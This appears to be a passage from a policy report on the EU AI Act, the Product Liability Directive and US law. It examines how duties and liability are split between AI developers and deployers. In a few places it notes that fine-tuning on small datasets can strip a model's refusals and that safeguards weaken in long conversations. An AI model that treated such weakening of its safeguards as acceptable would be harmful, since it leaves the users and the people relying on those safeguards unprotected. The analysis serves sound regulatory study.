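An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most high-risk systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

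#### A ban that already depends on foreseeability

The same amendment bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system for making the prohibited material. A provider can also break it without intending to, if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material.

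A developer has to prepare for users who simply ask for a forbidden image, and has to respond when reports show that its filter has failed. It probably doesn't have to prepare for someone who rebuilds the model. Fine-tuning is a harder case because it can remove many of a model's refusals with little effort. Courts may have to decide whether that makes it a "significant" modification.

### What developers have to tell deployers

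Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limits. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

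The European Commission's *Annex XII* page gives the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the rules on acceptable use, and the licence
- the ways it can interact with other software, and the tools needed to integrate it
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, such as the length of its context window
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
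- the type and origin of its training data

Some of this information would help the clinic. For example, it could use the length of the context window to estimate when a long chat might lose an earlier message. But the list doesn't include the results of safety tests, how well refusals hold up after fine-tuning, or how the model behaves after an hour of conversation. A developer could reasonably include these under the general duty to explain limits, but a deployer who receives only the minimum may learn the number of parameters without learning why the previous customer's safeguards failed.

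Article 25 of the Act goes further, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. It requires the original provider of an AI system to tell a new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and to supply technical documents and access for testing where relevant. The amendment also allows fines for breaching this duty. But the duty only applies when a high-risk system gets a new provider because it has changed hands or its purpose or design has changed, so it wouldn't cover the clinic's booking chatbot.

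The original provider can also avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in a contract might be enough. The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), are stricter on a related question, whether the original system is itself high-risk. According to the summary in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, terms that exclude high-risk uses aren't enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses. Schnurr points out a further uncertainty, which is that suppliers to a high-risk system have a separate duty to agree in writing on the information they will provide, and the Act has no matching exemption from it.

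Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from giving deployers documentation, unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information on how to use it. Even with that information, deployers may get the least tailored help with open models, which they can change more freely than any other kind.

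### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties in two ways, by changing a model or by changing a system.

The Commission considers a company that modifies a general-purpose model to be its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original. Even then, the company only has to document its own changes and the new training data. This interpretation doesn't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

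Few deployers will use close to a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a deployer would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold, assuming each token takes about the same compute. A set of 8,000 medical consultations with 500 tokens each comes to 4 million tokens, less than a millionth of that. Yet fine-tuning on that many consultations was enough to weaken the refusals of the clinical assistant in *SafeTune*. The threshold spares small companies paperwork, as the Commission intended, but it is a very poor measure of whether a model has lost its safeguards.

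Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of an AI system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to filter job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the chatbot and has only written a prompt and sent it some files. Whether the company becomes a provider is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. In that case nobody decided to build a hiring tool, and the company may not know that the assistant is being used as one.

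#### Which changes are substantial?

A modification is "substantial" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original safety assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should cover new tools, revised system prompts, replaced filters and changes in human oversight, as well as retraining. If the Commission agrees, deleting a warning from the prompt of a high-risk medical system could require a new assessment.

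Looking at one system at a time can still miss the danger. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from several companies. One program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. Another monitors patients after surgery and uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarm, which is lower for low-risk patients to spare the staff false alarms.

The maker of the first program then updates it, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. The maker had planned for such updates, so this one probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm program was tested with the old estimates. Some patients may now move into the low-risk group and get a less sensitive alarm, even though nobody has changed the alarm program. Schnurr asks who should be responsible, and the Act doesn't make this clear.

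### Liability for harm

The AI Act mainly lets authorities fine companies. Compensation for an injured person comes under other laws, including a new Product Liability Directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a deployer that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer.

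Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by children or by machine operators who lose concentration. That could matter a great deal for makers of talking toys, or for a company whose main safeguard is an approval prompt.

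A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed. That may be hard to prove when a fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice, because the same parameters produce both the old behaviour and the new.

Control also affects how long liability lasts. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. A developer keeps that control if it rents out a model, but gives up much of it if it releases the parameters.

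The directive covers injury and some damage to property and personal data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. PocketOS couldn't have used the directive to recover its costs either, because only individuals can claim and business data isn't covered.

The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 9 December, and each country has to write them into its own law. Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky.

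The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it. Interviewees in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one product. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back.

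#### The United States

The US has no federal law that divides duties between developers and deployers as the AI Act does. Claims for injury mostly depend on state law, and in many states a manufacturer has to allow for misuse it could have foreseen. Courts are still deciding how far this rule applies to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

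Regulators can act within their own fields, as NHTSA did with the Autopilot recall, and a jury can divide the blame, as one did in the *Benavides* case. An American company may therefore not learn what it should have foreseen until someone gets hurt. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to write down their predictions in advance, but this requirement will not apply before December 2027.

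### Who should be responsible?

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases each party's obligations on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These criteria are sensible, but they often point to different companies. The clinic controls whether its chatbot is told to ask for confirmation, but the developer is much better able to test how the model behaves without that instruction. Both benefit from the product, and each could have foreseen part of the problem.

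The best argument for holding developers responsible is that they know the model and can set its defaults. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. About three months later, PIRG demonstrated this with a teddy bear. A toy maker can test its own bear, but it can't retrain the model or see how the same weakness appears in other companies' products. When a developer improves a default, the change can reach thousands of products, including those of deployers who would never have read a safety guide.

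The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they know how the model is used and who uses it. The clinic knows that its receptionists have a queue of callers, that some patients are confused or in pain, and that a missed appointment with a heart specialist matters more than a missed routine check. It also decides what the chatbot can access and what happens after the chatbot answers. If the developer had to pay for every wrong booking, the clinic would have less reason to fix its connector.

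These arguments are partly compatible. Someone who favours holding developers responsible can accept that a deployer is to blame if it lies at sign-up or gives an agent a password it didn't need, and someone who favours holding deployers responsible can accept that a developer shouldn't hide a fault it knows about. The two sides disagree about ordinary changes that the developer allows and could have predicted, such as fine-tuning on harmless consultations. They differ on whether it is enough for the developer to warn the deployer that refusals may weaken, or whether the developer should have to test the result before letting the deployer use it.

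They also disagree about who has to find out about modifications. Schnurr notes that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and that it's unclear whether the provider has to look for such changes. If neither has to, both can truthfully say they didn't know.

Developers can't see downloaded models or much of their customers' software, so requiring them to monitor everything would work badly. A more practical rule would require them to share known failure modes with every deployer, rather than only with new providers of high-risk systems. They already have this information, so sharing it would take little effort. Deployers would then have to test the finished product against those failures, and could no longer claim they hadn't been told. A developer that runs the fine-tuning itself has little excuse for leaving a deployer, such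 as a clinic, to test whether the model still refuses what it should.

### What stricter control would cost

Rules that are too strict can make products less safe. If the provider of a medical system needs a new assessment whenever it rewrites a prompt, it may leave a bad prompt in place. Schnurr therefore wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. He acknowledges that this check would create work.

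Suppliers might also stop selling to the companies that most need good components. Schnurr warns that they may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duty to share information is vague or excessive. A hospital software company could then lose access to a strong model and have to use a weaker one, while a video game company would be unaffected.

A broad definition of "provider" would affect organisations that hardly consider themselves AI companies. Schnurr mentions university teachers who use a general AI assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work themselves. If this made the university the provider of a high-risk system, the university might ban the assistant, and some teachers would probably keep using it through personal accounts, as doctors have done.

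Closer monitoring has a downside for users, too, because it reduces their privacy. To find out whether patients really confirm their appointments, the developer would have to read conversations in which they describe their symptoms. Reviews before launch would avoid this, but they take time. A large company can plan for the delay, but a clinic with one programmer may not be able to.

Schnurr's examples are mostly hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate how many companies would drop a product or how much the others would pay. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the CERRE series that includes both papers, and all three could gain from lighter rules, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. His warnings about vague duties are convincing because the gaps are visible in the Act. They support clear rules more than weak ones, since a small deployer without a legal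 department is likely to suffer most from not knowing what it has to do.
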